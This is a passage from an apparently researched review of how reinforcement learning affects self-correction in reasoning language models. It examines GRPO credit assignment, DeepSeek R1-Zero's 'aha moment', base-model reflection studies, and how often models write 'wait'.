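Across tests in chemistry, biology and earth science, average accuracy after the message rose from 38% to 51% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 45% to 56% for one with 9 billion. Xu, Zhou and colleagues also added the components one at a time for the larger model. A plain reward for the final answer left the gain from revision almost unchanged, at 0.2 points. Rewarding the change in correctness raised the gain to 4.2 points, and then adjusting the weights raised it to 6.4.

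The last step, to 9.0, came from a separate model that reads the candidate answers and picks one, so the gain comes from the system more than from the trained reviser. The size of the penalty for staying wrong also mattered. At 0.1 it encouraged useful repairs, but at 0.4 the model repaired fewer wrong answers and abandoned more right ones.

### Rewarding only the final answer

SCoRe and ReCrit can compare two attempts because a program separates them. A free-form chain of thought has no such boundary, so the simplest way to train it is with an outcome reward. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, and the Kimi Team did the same after their warm-up.

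DeepSeek's algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets an advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes its tokens up or down in probability:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

With an outcome reward, every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

Suppose the model writes four answers to the pen problem. All four contain the slip 26 × 3 = 68 and then compute 84 − 68 = 16. Three stop there. The fourth continues with "Wait", changes 68 to 78 and answers 6. The fourth gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The fourth answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each of the others has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

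The +1.73 applies to the whole of the fourth answer, so training reinforces its slip along with its repair. Whether the slip becomes more likely overall depends on the rest of the group. Here the other three made the same one, and adding up the advantages for each piece of text gives:

| Text | Answers that contain it | Sum of advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 × 12 = 84 | All four | 0 |
| 26 × 3 = 68, then 84 − 68 = 16 | All four | 0 |
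| Stopping and answering 16 | The three wrong ones | −1.73 |
| "Wait" and the correction to 78 | The right one | +1.73 |

The pushes on the shared steps approximately cancel, so the update mainly affects whether the model stops or checks after writing 16. The cancellation is not exact in practice because an update also depends on each token's probability and, in some versions, on the length of the answer. If the other three answers had failed for a different reason, such as misreading the number of boxes, nothing would offset the +1.73 on the slip, and the model would become more likely to make it.

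The sums change as the model improves. With one clean solution, one recovered solution and two failures, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The slip now has a total of −1 and the "Wait" still has +1, so training discourages the slip and encourages the check. Once all four answers are right, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. An outcome reward therefore encourages checking most on problems where the model often slips but sometimes recovers by checking.

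Many reinforcement learning systems assign credit more finely with a value function, usually a second network that estimates from a partial answer how likely it is to succeed. The estimate would drop when the model wrote 68, and training would penalise that step. The Kimi Team left out the value function. Doing so saves computation, but they also argued that a wrong step can be well worth taking in training if the model recovers, because that is how it learns trial and error. Their algorithm credits the chain as a whole, as GRPO does, but differs in several details. For example, it subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the correct answer above would get +0.75 and the three wrong ones −0.25.

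The Kimi Team offer this as a hypothesis, and it isn't obviously right. An accurate value function would lower its estimate at 68 and raise it again at the correction, so training would discourage the mistake and still reward the correction. With fewer mistakes, though, the model might get less practice at recovering from them.

To reduce rewards for lucky answers, the Kimi Team excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions from training, along with any question that a model could guess within eight tries without a chain of thought. Because responses grew considerably longer during training, they also added a reward term that ranges from +0.5 for a correct response that is the shortest in its group to −0.5 for one that is the longest. This term favours solutions without mistakes over those that make and correct them, since corrections take more tokens. It also counts against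 checks that find no error, even sensible ones.

Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on the 2024 AIME, a demanding American high-school math competition, and 96.2% on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. OpenAI's o1 scored 74.4% and 94.8%. The Kimi Team reached these scores without tree search, a value function or a reward for individual steps, which strongly supports the view that the search can take place in the chain of thought. The results are weaker evidence about where the reflection came from, because the warm-up examples already contained it.

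### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI had announced o1 four months earlier and said much less about its training. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. Through this training, o1 learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, to break hard steps into simpler ones, and to try another approach when one wasn't working. Its accuracy improved with more training and more time spent thinking.

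The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024), a safety report from that December, lists public, licensed and in-house data among the pretraining sources and mentions "reasoning data" without describing it. In OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a talk given three weeks after the announcement, three researchers explained the motivation for using reinforcement learning. People rarely write down their inner monologue, so there was little of it to train on, and the researchers hoped a model would develop its own way of reasoning instead. They said error correction was one of the behaviours that emerged.

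None of these accounts specifies the algorithm, the reward, the training problems, or whether o1 imitated example chains before reinforcement learning began. Without that last fact, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the error correction emerged during reinforcement learning. Later documents added little. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) again referred to large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* found the company's account of how it acquired its data unclear.

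OpenAI also hid o1's chains of thought from users and showed a summary instead, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor chains that it had not trained to look presentable. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) points out that researchers testing o1 could see how many tokens the model had used for thinking but not what it had written.

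Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, changed his guess about how o1 works within a few months. In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, he thought o1 was searching over text and might use several models at once, even though an OpenAI representative had called it a "model" and "not a system". In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he argued that it could be one long chain, trained mostly on problems with checkable answers, with other models perhaps helping to repair failed attempts. He also observed that when his team trained another model, Tülu 3, on outcome rewards for longer than was useful, it began to write "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain. Kimi k1.5 and R1-Zero have since shown that the simpler single-chain recipe works, which makes Lambert's second guess more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

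### Training the critic and the writer together

A developer who wants accurate checks can also reward them directly, within the same model that does the reasoning.

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow each reasoning step with a short critique and a verdict of correct or incorrect. The model first learned to imitate about 5,000 of its own solutions, to which GPT-5 had added critiques. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then rewarded right final answers, proper formatting, and a last verdict that correctly judged the final answer. The reward for the verdict affected only the critique tokens, so it didn't disturb the reasoning. Nobody labelled the earlier steps as correct or incorrect, but the researchers expected better final verdicts to improve the earlier verdicts, much as a reward for the final answer improves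 the steps that lead to it.

Across five mathematics tests, the model trained by imitation alone rarely rejected its own final answers, flagging 11% of the wrong ones and 1% of the correct ones. Reinforcement learning without the reward for verdicts raised these rates to 21% and 4%, and the full method, which includes that reward, raised them to 43% and 10%. Rewarding verdicts therefore doubled the share of wrong answers the model caught, but it still approved more than half of them.

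The model's accuracy at solving problems rose from 41.2% to 48.4%. When a prompt switched the critiques off, accuracy was 48.5%. Xu, Lan and colleagues present this as a convenience, since users can save tokens when they don't need the commentary. But it also means that writing the critiques didn't measurably help the model reach its answers. The critiques are a form of monitoring, with little sign that they control what the model does next. The starting model was already a reasoning model, so it may have kept checking its work within the ordinary steps.

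Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had a greater need for such judgements in *DeepSeekMath-V2* because they wanted a model that writes proofs, and a proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. They found that when a model wrote and assessed a proof in one output, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound, with minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed), and reinforcement learning rewarded the verifier for matching their scores. But the verifier could still give a bad proof the right low score while citing flaws that weren't there. To prevent this, they trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the flaws cited in an analysis are real and justify the score. After they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, the average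 rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The proof writer started from the verifier's parameters. It produces a proof and a self-assessment in one output, and if the format is correct its reward is

0.76 × *R*(proof) + 0.24 × *R*(self-assessment)

*R*(proof) is the verifier's score. *R*(self-assessment) is the product of two numbers: 1 minus the gap between the model's own score and the verifier's, and the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. The highest possible rewards are:

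| Verifier's score for the proof | The model's own score | Highest reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

For any given proof, the model gets the most reward for assessing it honestly and supporting that assessment with sound analysis. It gets more for a better proof than for honestly assessing a worse one, so the best strategy is to find and fix flaws while still reasoning, before finishing the proof. But the model is rewarded for agreeing with the verifier, so it can also learn the verifier's mistakes.

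The trained model could pick out its better proofs. Shao and colleagues generated 32 proofs for each of a set of Olympiad-level problems and found that the one the model rated highest was much better than the average. This test was not fully independent, because the proofs were graded by the same verifier that had supplied the training reward. Human experts graded the system's competition answers. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

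Those results took more than one chain of thought. On hard problems, the model often identified its proof as invalid but reached the limit of 128,000 tokens before it could fix every error. In one experiment, a program prompted it again with its previous proof and assessment, up to seven times, and stopped early if the model gave its own proof full marks. For the competitions, a larger program started with 64 proofs of each problem, collected 64 assessments of each proof, and had the model rewrite the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. A single model wrote and assessed all the proofs, and external code decided which ones to keep and when to try again.

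## Did reinforcement learning create the "aha moment", or did base models already reflect?

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no example reasoning chains, so the model became the standard test of whether a reward for right answers can produce reflection by itself. People who say the reward produced reflection may mean that the base model did not reflect before training, that reflection appeared suddenly partway through, or that the trained model reflects more often. Most base models already reflect occasionally, and reinforcement learning makes many of them do it more. The evidence that reflection appeared suddenly is thin, and in R1-Zero it mostly concerns the use of one word.

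### DeepSeek's evidence

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, using GRPO on problems whose answers a program could check. The model earned one reward for a right answer and another for putting its reasoning between the proper tags. The prompt told it to think before answering but didn't mention checking or reflection. DeepSeek left out such instructions on purpose, to see what developed without them.

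In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, DeepSeek reported that accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The final figure in a revised version is 77.9%. The average human competitor scored 37.8%. The model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek wrote that reflection and the exploration of other approaches "arise spontaneously" as the model spends longer on a problem.

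The "aha moment" is a passage in which an intermediate version of the model tries to find the sum of the real solutions of √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*, where *a* > 1. The model squares both sides twice to get *x*⁴ − 2*ax*² − *x* + (*a*² − *a*) = 0. After a gap in the printed text, it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model had learned to spend more time on a problem by re-evaluating its first approach.

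The "aha moment" passage is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The algebra printed before the interruption is correct, the second attempt opens with the same step as the first, and the excerpt ends before any answer. It shows the model expressing doubt and starting over, but not whether the model had made a mistake or fixed one.

DeepSeek published better evidence in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature* in September 2025. Three experts chose ten words that suggest reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". DeepSeek counted these words over about 10,000 training steps, and the total rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. But "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000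 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages.

During peer review, DeepSeek cut back on language that made the model sound human and clarified what kinds of data it had used, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The revised paper's conclusion is also more careful about causes. In it, DeepSeek writes that reflection and self-verification "appeared to emerge organically", and that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power can unlock. This is much closer to the critics' position than the earlier wording, "arise spontaneously".

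### What was in the base model's training data?

R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning, but its base model may still have learned from examples of reflection. DeepSeek reports in the Nature supplement that it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add model-generated text. But DeepSeek found that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and acknowledges that the base model may have gained knowledge from them indirectly.

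DeepSeek also says that the data included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many written-out reasoning traces. It says this material let the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then picked out the good ones. Early in reinforcement learning, the model already solved roughly 55% of the hardest category of MATH problems, and it later solved about 90%.

Some researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the Nature referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told a Nature reporter that he couldn't be completely sure of this. But he said other labs' replications suggested that the recipe works without such copying.

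The dates also limit what the base model could have copied. Its training data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, and OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought even then. The model-written pages in the data must therefore have come mostly from ordinary chatbots, which wrote much shorter reasoning. Those pages could still have contained some self-corrections, as could forum threads where people change their minds while working through a problem. DeepSeek hasn't released the data, so outsiders can't count these passages.

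### Did base models reflect before reinforcement learning?

The first systematic challenge to DeepSeek's account came within weeks. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 MATH problems to base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math, Rho-Math and Llama 3 families. They sampled eight answers to each problem at each of ten temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks the next token. They then searched the resulting 40,000 answers per model for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again".

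Every model family except Llama 3 produced such phrases with no further training. Liu and colleagues therefore placed the aha moment at "epoch 0", before any reinforcement learning. The Qwen2.5 models reflected the most, and most of the small open projects that claimed to reproduce R1-Zero's aha moment had started from them.

The pilot study did not include DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that became R1-Zero. The following month, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran that model on 500 MATH problems with R1-Zero's prompt. They report that it, too, produced a decent amount of self-reflection. They also say that Yeo, Tong and colleagues had raised the same doubt about open replications, whose base models already used reflective words.

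The researchers combined two methods of detecting reflection so that each could screen out the other's mistakes. One method searched for 15 phrases, including "double-check", "re-examine" and "think again". This can raise false alarms, for example when a solution tries values of *k* in turn and includes an instruction to increase *k* and "check again". The other method used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether an answer showed reflection. In one case, it flagged an answer that had only moved from one candidate number to the next.

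Their count is also generous because it includes any problem where at least one of the eight answers contains reflection. If a model independently reflected in 5% of its answers, about a third of the problems would still count. The result shows that DeepSeek-V3-Base could reflect, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model did.

In one answer about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base writes "awkward silence" as a stage direction, then "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." This sounds more like an internet forum than a textbook, which fits a model trained on web pages. In another answer, it writes "Aha!" after coming up with a trigonometric identity, but it isn't correcting anything.

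These results don't necessarily contradict DeepSeek's finding that "wait" was nearly absent early in training, because the two teams mostly counted different words. Liu and colleagues excluded "wait" because it caused too many false alarms, and DeepSeek's list lacks words such as "rethink" and "reconsider". A base model that sometimes writes "let's check again" and very rarely writes "wait" would fit both sets of results.

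#### Planting errors in a half-trained model

Researchers at Essential AI looked for reflection earlier in training. For *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), they tested 40 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points during training) from OLMo-2, a family of fully open models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

Essential AI tests whether a checkpoint can recover from a mistake by supplying the mistake, rather than waiting for the model to make a suitable one. A stronger model takes a correct chain of thought and introduces a small error that leads to a wrong answer. The researchers put this faulty chain in the prompt, add "Wait," at the end, and let the checkpoint continue. The checkpoint passes if it still reaches the right answer. In a harder version, the faulty chain is one of the checkpoint's own failed attempts.

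Both versions used six problem sets covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, which gave 240 pairs of checkpoint and problem set. The checkpoint recovered at least once from planted errors in 231 of these pairs, and from its own errors in 154. Recovery from planted errors also improved with more pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of pretraining compute.

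One success in a whole problem set is a very lenient standard, though, and Essential AI counts every right answer as reflection, even if the model never mentions the error. The model could have ignored the faulty chain and solved the problem afresh. The researchers therefore used a second model to find answers that explicitly acknowledged a mistake. The second model was rarely wrong when it flagged an answer, but it missed between a quarter and two-fifths of the cases that people had identified. Reflection on planted errors also became more common under this stricter measure as pretraining went on.

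A larger complication is that the researchers supplied the word "Wait." One early 7B checkpoint, trained on only 38 billion tokens, continued with the sensible objection that 42.6 is not a whole number, but the prompt had already signalled that something might be wrong.

Essential AI tested the effect of the cue on grade-school mathematics problems. Without any cue, checkpoints recovered from some planted errors, mostly without mentioning them. They recovered far more often with "Wait, I made a mistake," while performance with "Wait," alone fell in between. When a checkpoint responded to "Wait," by acknowledging an error, it did about as well as with the longer cue; otherwise, it did about as well as with no cue.

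So pretraining gives models some ability to use a doubt that is already in the text. The weaker results on their own errors suggest that they often wouldn't raise the doubt themselves. But that comparison slightly understates their ability, because Essential AI kept only problems that every checkpoint of a given size had failed, and some of these were probably too hard to solve even after the model noticed a mistake.

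#### Base models that hardly reflect

The best evidence that some base models barely reflected before reinforcement learning comes from outside the Qwen family. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied zero-RL to ten base models, using about 8,000 school and competition mathematics problems for each and rewarding only right answers. GPT-4o then read the models' answers to Olympiad-level problems and labelled four behaviours, a different method from counting words. The behaviours were two forms of reflection, verification and backtracking, along with subgoal setting and enumeration (working through the possible cases).

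| Base model | What changed during training |
| --- | --- |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50% of answers |
| Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold from a low level |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B and 1.5B | Subgoal setting rose four- to fivefold, with smaller gains in verification and enumeration |
| Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B | All four behaviours were common from the start and changed little |
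| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Reflection stayed rare |

The starting model makes a large difference. Zeng and colleagues attribute the Qwen models' early reflection to large amounts of synthetic data in their pretraining. Liu and colleagues suspected something similar, because Qwen2.5 base models answered every question, even with no prompt template to mark it as one, instead of sometimes just continuing the text. Projects that started from Qwen2.5 were therefore a poor test of whether reinforcement learning can produce reflection in a model that lacks it.

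Mistral-Small-24B is a much better test, and Zeng and colleagues describe its reflection as emerging from scratch. But even a reflection rate of nearly 0% may be enough for reinforcement learning to build on. They sampled eight answers per problem, so one pass through 8,000 problems produces 64,000 answers. If only one in a thousand contained a useful check, there would still be 64 of them, and training could reinforce those that led to right answers when other attempts failed. Nobody has shown that reflection was impossible for any of these models before training.

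In a practical sense, it could still be fair to say that training "created" reflection. Users would almost never have seen the original Mistral model check its work, whereas the trained model did so in about half of its answers to such problems. The trained model also solved problems that the original didn't solve with many more tries. When Zeng and colleagues gave both models up to 128 attempts at each competition problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, the trained model stayed 13 to 30 percentage points ahead. They take this as evidence that training did more than reorder answers the base model was already likely to give. The result doesn't show how much of the lead came from reflection, because other parts of the model's reasoning changed too.

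### Did reflection appear suddenly?

The spike in "wait" after step 8,000 is the strongest sign of a sudden change in R1-Zero. But the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* records that DeepSeek doubled the model's maximum output length at about step 8,200. Long, hesitant chains of reasoning that had previously hit the limit and earned no reward could now finish and earn one. DeepSeek hasn't reported a run without this change, so nobody can say how much of the spike it caused. It can't explain all of the model's use of "wait", because the word was already appearing occasionally thousands of steps earlier.

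A steady process can also look sudden on a graph. As a phrase becomes more common in sampled answers, it gets more chances to be reinforced. Suppose, for illustration, that a useful phrase starts in 1 answer out of 10,000 and doubles in frequency every 500 steps. It would appear in fewer than 1% of answers after 3,000 steps and in about 41% after 6,000. On a linear scale, the curve would look flat for the first 3,000 steps and then rise steeply, even though the growth rate never changed. A spike by itself therefore doesn't demonstrate a moment of discovery.

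In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for a sudden jump during training, found none, and concluded that there is probably no distinct aha moment. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The model showed some reflection, exploration and verification by step 10. Its average answer grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 over the first 1,000 steps, and words such as "check" and "verify" became slowly and steadily more common over the first 1,800.

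The main run started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so it can't show whether a base model would have reflected from the start. It is more useful for learning about timing. A run from the base model had almost the same curves for accuracy, reward and answer length.

They also noticed that their model often wrote "re-evaluate" and almost never "reevaluate", and they suggest this is because the hyphenated spelling was more common in its pretraining data. Liu and colleagues likewise found that each family of base models had its own characteristic phrases. If reinforcement learning were inventing reflection, there would be little reason to expect one spelling to dominate. The pattern fits better with the idea that training strengthens habits of wording that a model already has.

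Researchers had also interpreted a sudden increase in answer length as an aha moment. In many replications, answers first got shorter and then abruptly longer. Liu and colleagues reproduced this pattern by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the Stream of Search experiments. They gave a reward of 0 for an answer the program couldn't parse, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the proper format and 1 for a right answer.

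Until step 88, the model mostly learned to earn the 0.1 format reward. The easiest way was to stop before the length limit and put an answer in the right place, which eliminated long, rambling failures and lowered the average length. After that, the model could earn more only by solving puzzles, and it began to retry more often, which made its answers longer. Length fell and then rose because of the order in which the model learned to earn the two rewards, and the base model could already retry before training.

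### Did reflection become more frequent?

The critics mostly agree with DeepSeek that reinforcement learning makes self-reflection more frequent. Liu and colleagues found more of it in R1-Zero than in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it was trained from, on the same problems. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, self-reflection also increased in Mistral-Small-24B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. The main exception is the larger Qwen models, which already reflected a lot before training and changed little.

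DeepSeek's count of ten words is less informative than it looks, because R1-Zero's answers also became much longer. Liu and colleagues measured average lengths on MATH problems:

| Type of answer | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 621 characters | 4,965 characters |
| Wrong | 1,039 characters | 8,206 characters |

Both kinds of answer became about eight times as long. If the ten words had kept the same share of the text, their number would have risen about eightfold, more than the five- to sevenfold increase DeepSeek reports. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek doesn't say which outputs it counted and may have used different problems. The list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in any long explanation. The count is evidence that an average answer contained more reflective words by the end of training, but it doesn't show that reflection took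 up a larger share of the text. The rise in "wait", from almost nothing, is much harder to explain by length alone.

#### Why longer answers are weak evidence

Some of the growth in length may come from the training algorithm. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but in the form that Liu and colleagues analysed, it also divides each answer's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in that answer. In the pen problem with one right answer and three wrong ones, the advantages were +1.73 and −0.58. Dividing them by length gives the push on each token:

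| Answer | If it has 50 tokens | If it has 500 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | +0.0346 | +0.0035 |
| Wrong | −0.0116 | −0.0012 |

Each token in the long wrong answer gets only a tenth of the penalty that a token in the short wrong answer gets. Over many updates, the model may therefore drift towards longer wrong answers, whether or not the extra text contains any checking. For right answers, the bias favours short ones.

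Liu and colleagues removed this division by length and the division by the group's standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each algorithm. With both, answers at first grew longer as the reward increased. With ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off, which Dr. GRPO largely prevented. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers on test problems, with no loss of accuracy. Part of the growth in length therefore seems to go with better reasoning, and part is a side effect of the formula.

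It isn't clear how far this applies to R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length, and DeepSeek hasn't released the training code that would show whether its implementation did. The bias should also have made right answers shorter, but R1-Zero's became eight times longer. The argument is stronger for the open replications. Liu and colleagues found division by length in all five of the public training programs they checked, even though those programs implement a different algorithm whose published formula doesn't include it.

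Other results count against using length as a measure of reflection. When Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, the number of reflective phrases did not consistently rise and fall with the length of its answers. Zeng and colleagues saw answers get longer in nine of their ten models, including Qwen models whose reflection barely changed. Mistral-7B's longer answers were incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

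#### Did more reflection go with better answers?

R1-Zero reflected more than its base model and was far more accurate, but the reflection may not have caused the improvement. As a partial test, Liu and colleagues took problems on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight tries, sampled 100 more answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection on each problem. On nearly half of the problems, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

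This finding is a reason not to treat every "let me re-examine this" as progress, but it doesn't show that reflection was useless. The model may be more likely to reflect when an attempt is already going badly, so reflection could rescue some of these attempts and still be associated with average or poor results. R1-Zero also solves most MATH problems, and reflection can't raise accuracy on a problem that the model always gets right. Such problems would count among those where reflection brought no advantage.

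The base models' reflections were also often ineffective. In the pilot study, some of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's reflections confirmed a right answer or corrected a wrong one, while others changed a right answer to a wrong one or repeated themselves without reaching a right one. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflective phrases occurred in wrong answers, which is partly to be expected because a weak model gets many problems wrong anyway. Liu and colleagues called reflection that doesn't lead to a better solution "superficial", and proposed that reinforcement learning mainly turns it into effective reflection.

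## What does reinforcement learning change in reflection that a model already has?

Zero-RL rarely makes a model start writing "wait". If the model already writes the word because of earlier training, reinforcement learning can make it more frequent, leave its frequency unchanged or eliminate it, depending on the recipe. Researchers have tested whether "wait" becomes a better sign of a mistake in only one zero-RL run, OLMo-3. It did, although the model wrote the word more often after correct steps too. Experiments that examine more than the word itself suggest that training mostly changes when a model uses habits it already has. Researchers still disagree about whether training can also add abilities that the base model lacked.

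### Where does "wait" come from?

If reinforcement learning invented this kind of reflection, models that never wrote "wait" before should start writing it. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou et al., 2026) counted the word in the output of 120 released or final models and grouped many of them by how they were trained. Most of the counts come from MATH-500, 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. A model counted as writing "wait" if it did so at least once per 20,000 tokens.

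| Training | Models that write "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-RL from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base model that writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 zero-RL runs started from nine Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral base models. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, for example, went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. In the three Qwen2.5-Math runs that Kou and colleagues trained themselves, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not take its place, and almost every opener of this kind was "however".

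The accuracy gains overstate how much the models' reasoning improved. In Kou and colleagues' tables, Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.8%, 35.8% or 50.4% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, depending on the set-up used with each recipe. Some of what zero-RL teaches is therefore how to answer in the expected form. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) likewise reports that most of the improvement in its short runs was formatting. Another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy under lenient grading from 30.0% to 40.8%, a smaller but real gain in reasoning.

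The exception among the 18 is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B. The base model produced "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model produced it about once in 3,400, mostly to introduce corrections. Kou and colleagues suspect that the behavior was latent in the base model, whose pretraining included a stage rich in reasoning and synthetic data. The larger Qwen3-14B, trained with the same recipe, stayed below the threshold.

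Models trained on reasoning traces write very differently from zero-RL models, even when they share a base model. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, which is also the base of Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, on R1's reasoning, and the resulting model writes "wait" 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues single out one exception among the trace-trained models, an Nvidia model that opens its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

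These comparisons are observational, since the models differ in data and recipe as well as in whether their training included reasoning traces. They also don't explain why "wait" surged late in R1-Zero's training, a pattern that 17 of these 18 runs don't show. Kou and colleagues studied reinforcement learning only on models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the difference could come from R1-Zero's much larger size, its longer training or something in its pretraining data.

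The question is getting harder to study because newer base models tend to use the word already. All four Qwen3.5 base models in the collection write it between 0.93 and 1.96 times per 1,000 tokens.

### One recipe multiplies the word and another erases it

The developers of OLMo-3 released checkpoints from every stage of training, so Kou and colleagues could date the word's arrival in the 7-billion-parameter model.

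| Stage | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of pretraining | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| After mid-training | 4.03 | 35.7% |
| Finished base model | 4.94 | 51.2% |
| After zero-RL | 12.68 | 84.9% |

The model started using "wait" during mid-training, on data that included reasoning traces. The count from before mid-training is slightly less informative than it looks, because the model solved almost none of the problems then and did little reasoning in which "wait" could appear. Human annotators judged only 15 of 27 sampled uses from after mid-training to be reflective.

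Zero-RL then raised the rate to a peak of 17.0 before it fell back. The share of uses of "wait" in the form "Wait," with a capital and a comma fell from 89% to 38%, and the sentences that it opened shrank from about 12 words to 6. On one problem, the base model wrote the word 10 times and the final model 36 times. The base model used it to question a result ("Wait, is that correct?"), while the final model also used it to restate values that were already right ("Wait, 2 is 2/1.").

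In other runs, the frequency of "wait" changed much less. Zero-RL on MiMo-7B, another base model that already wrote it, raised the rate from 4.95 to 6.62. When OLMo-3's developers applied reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, the rate rose only from 3.9 to 4.5. Kou and colleagues also trained the OLMo-3 base model with their own version of GRPO, without the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. After 400 steps, the rate had fallen to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas in the developers' run from the same base model it had risen to 1.58 times by then. So reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model that already writes "wait" write it more often.

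In one experiment, reinforcement learning stopped a model from writing "Wait" altogether. Kou and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it didn't write it once in about 3.1 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

Pressure to write shorter answers does not seem to explain why "wait" disappeared during training. Such pressure was possible, because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit the 3,072-token limit and earned no reward. But the word disappeared just as fast from answers that finished within the limit, and it disappeared again when Kou and colleagues raised the limit to 8,192 tokens.

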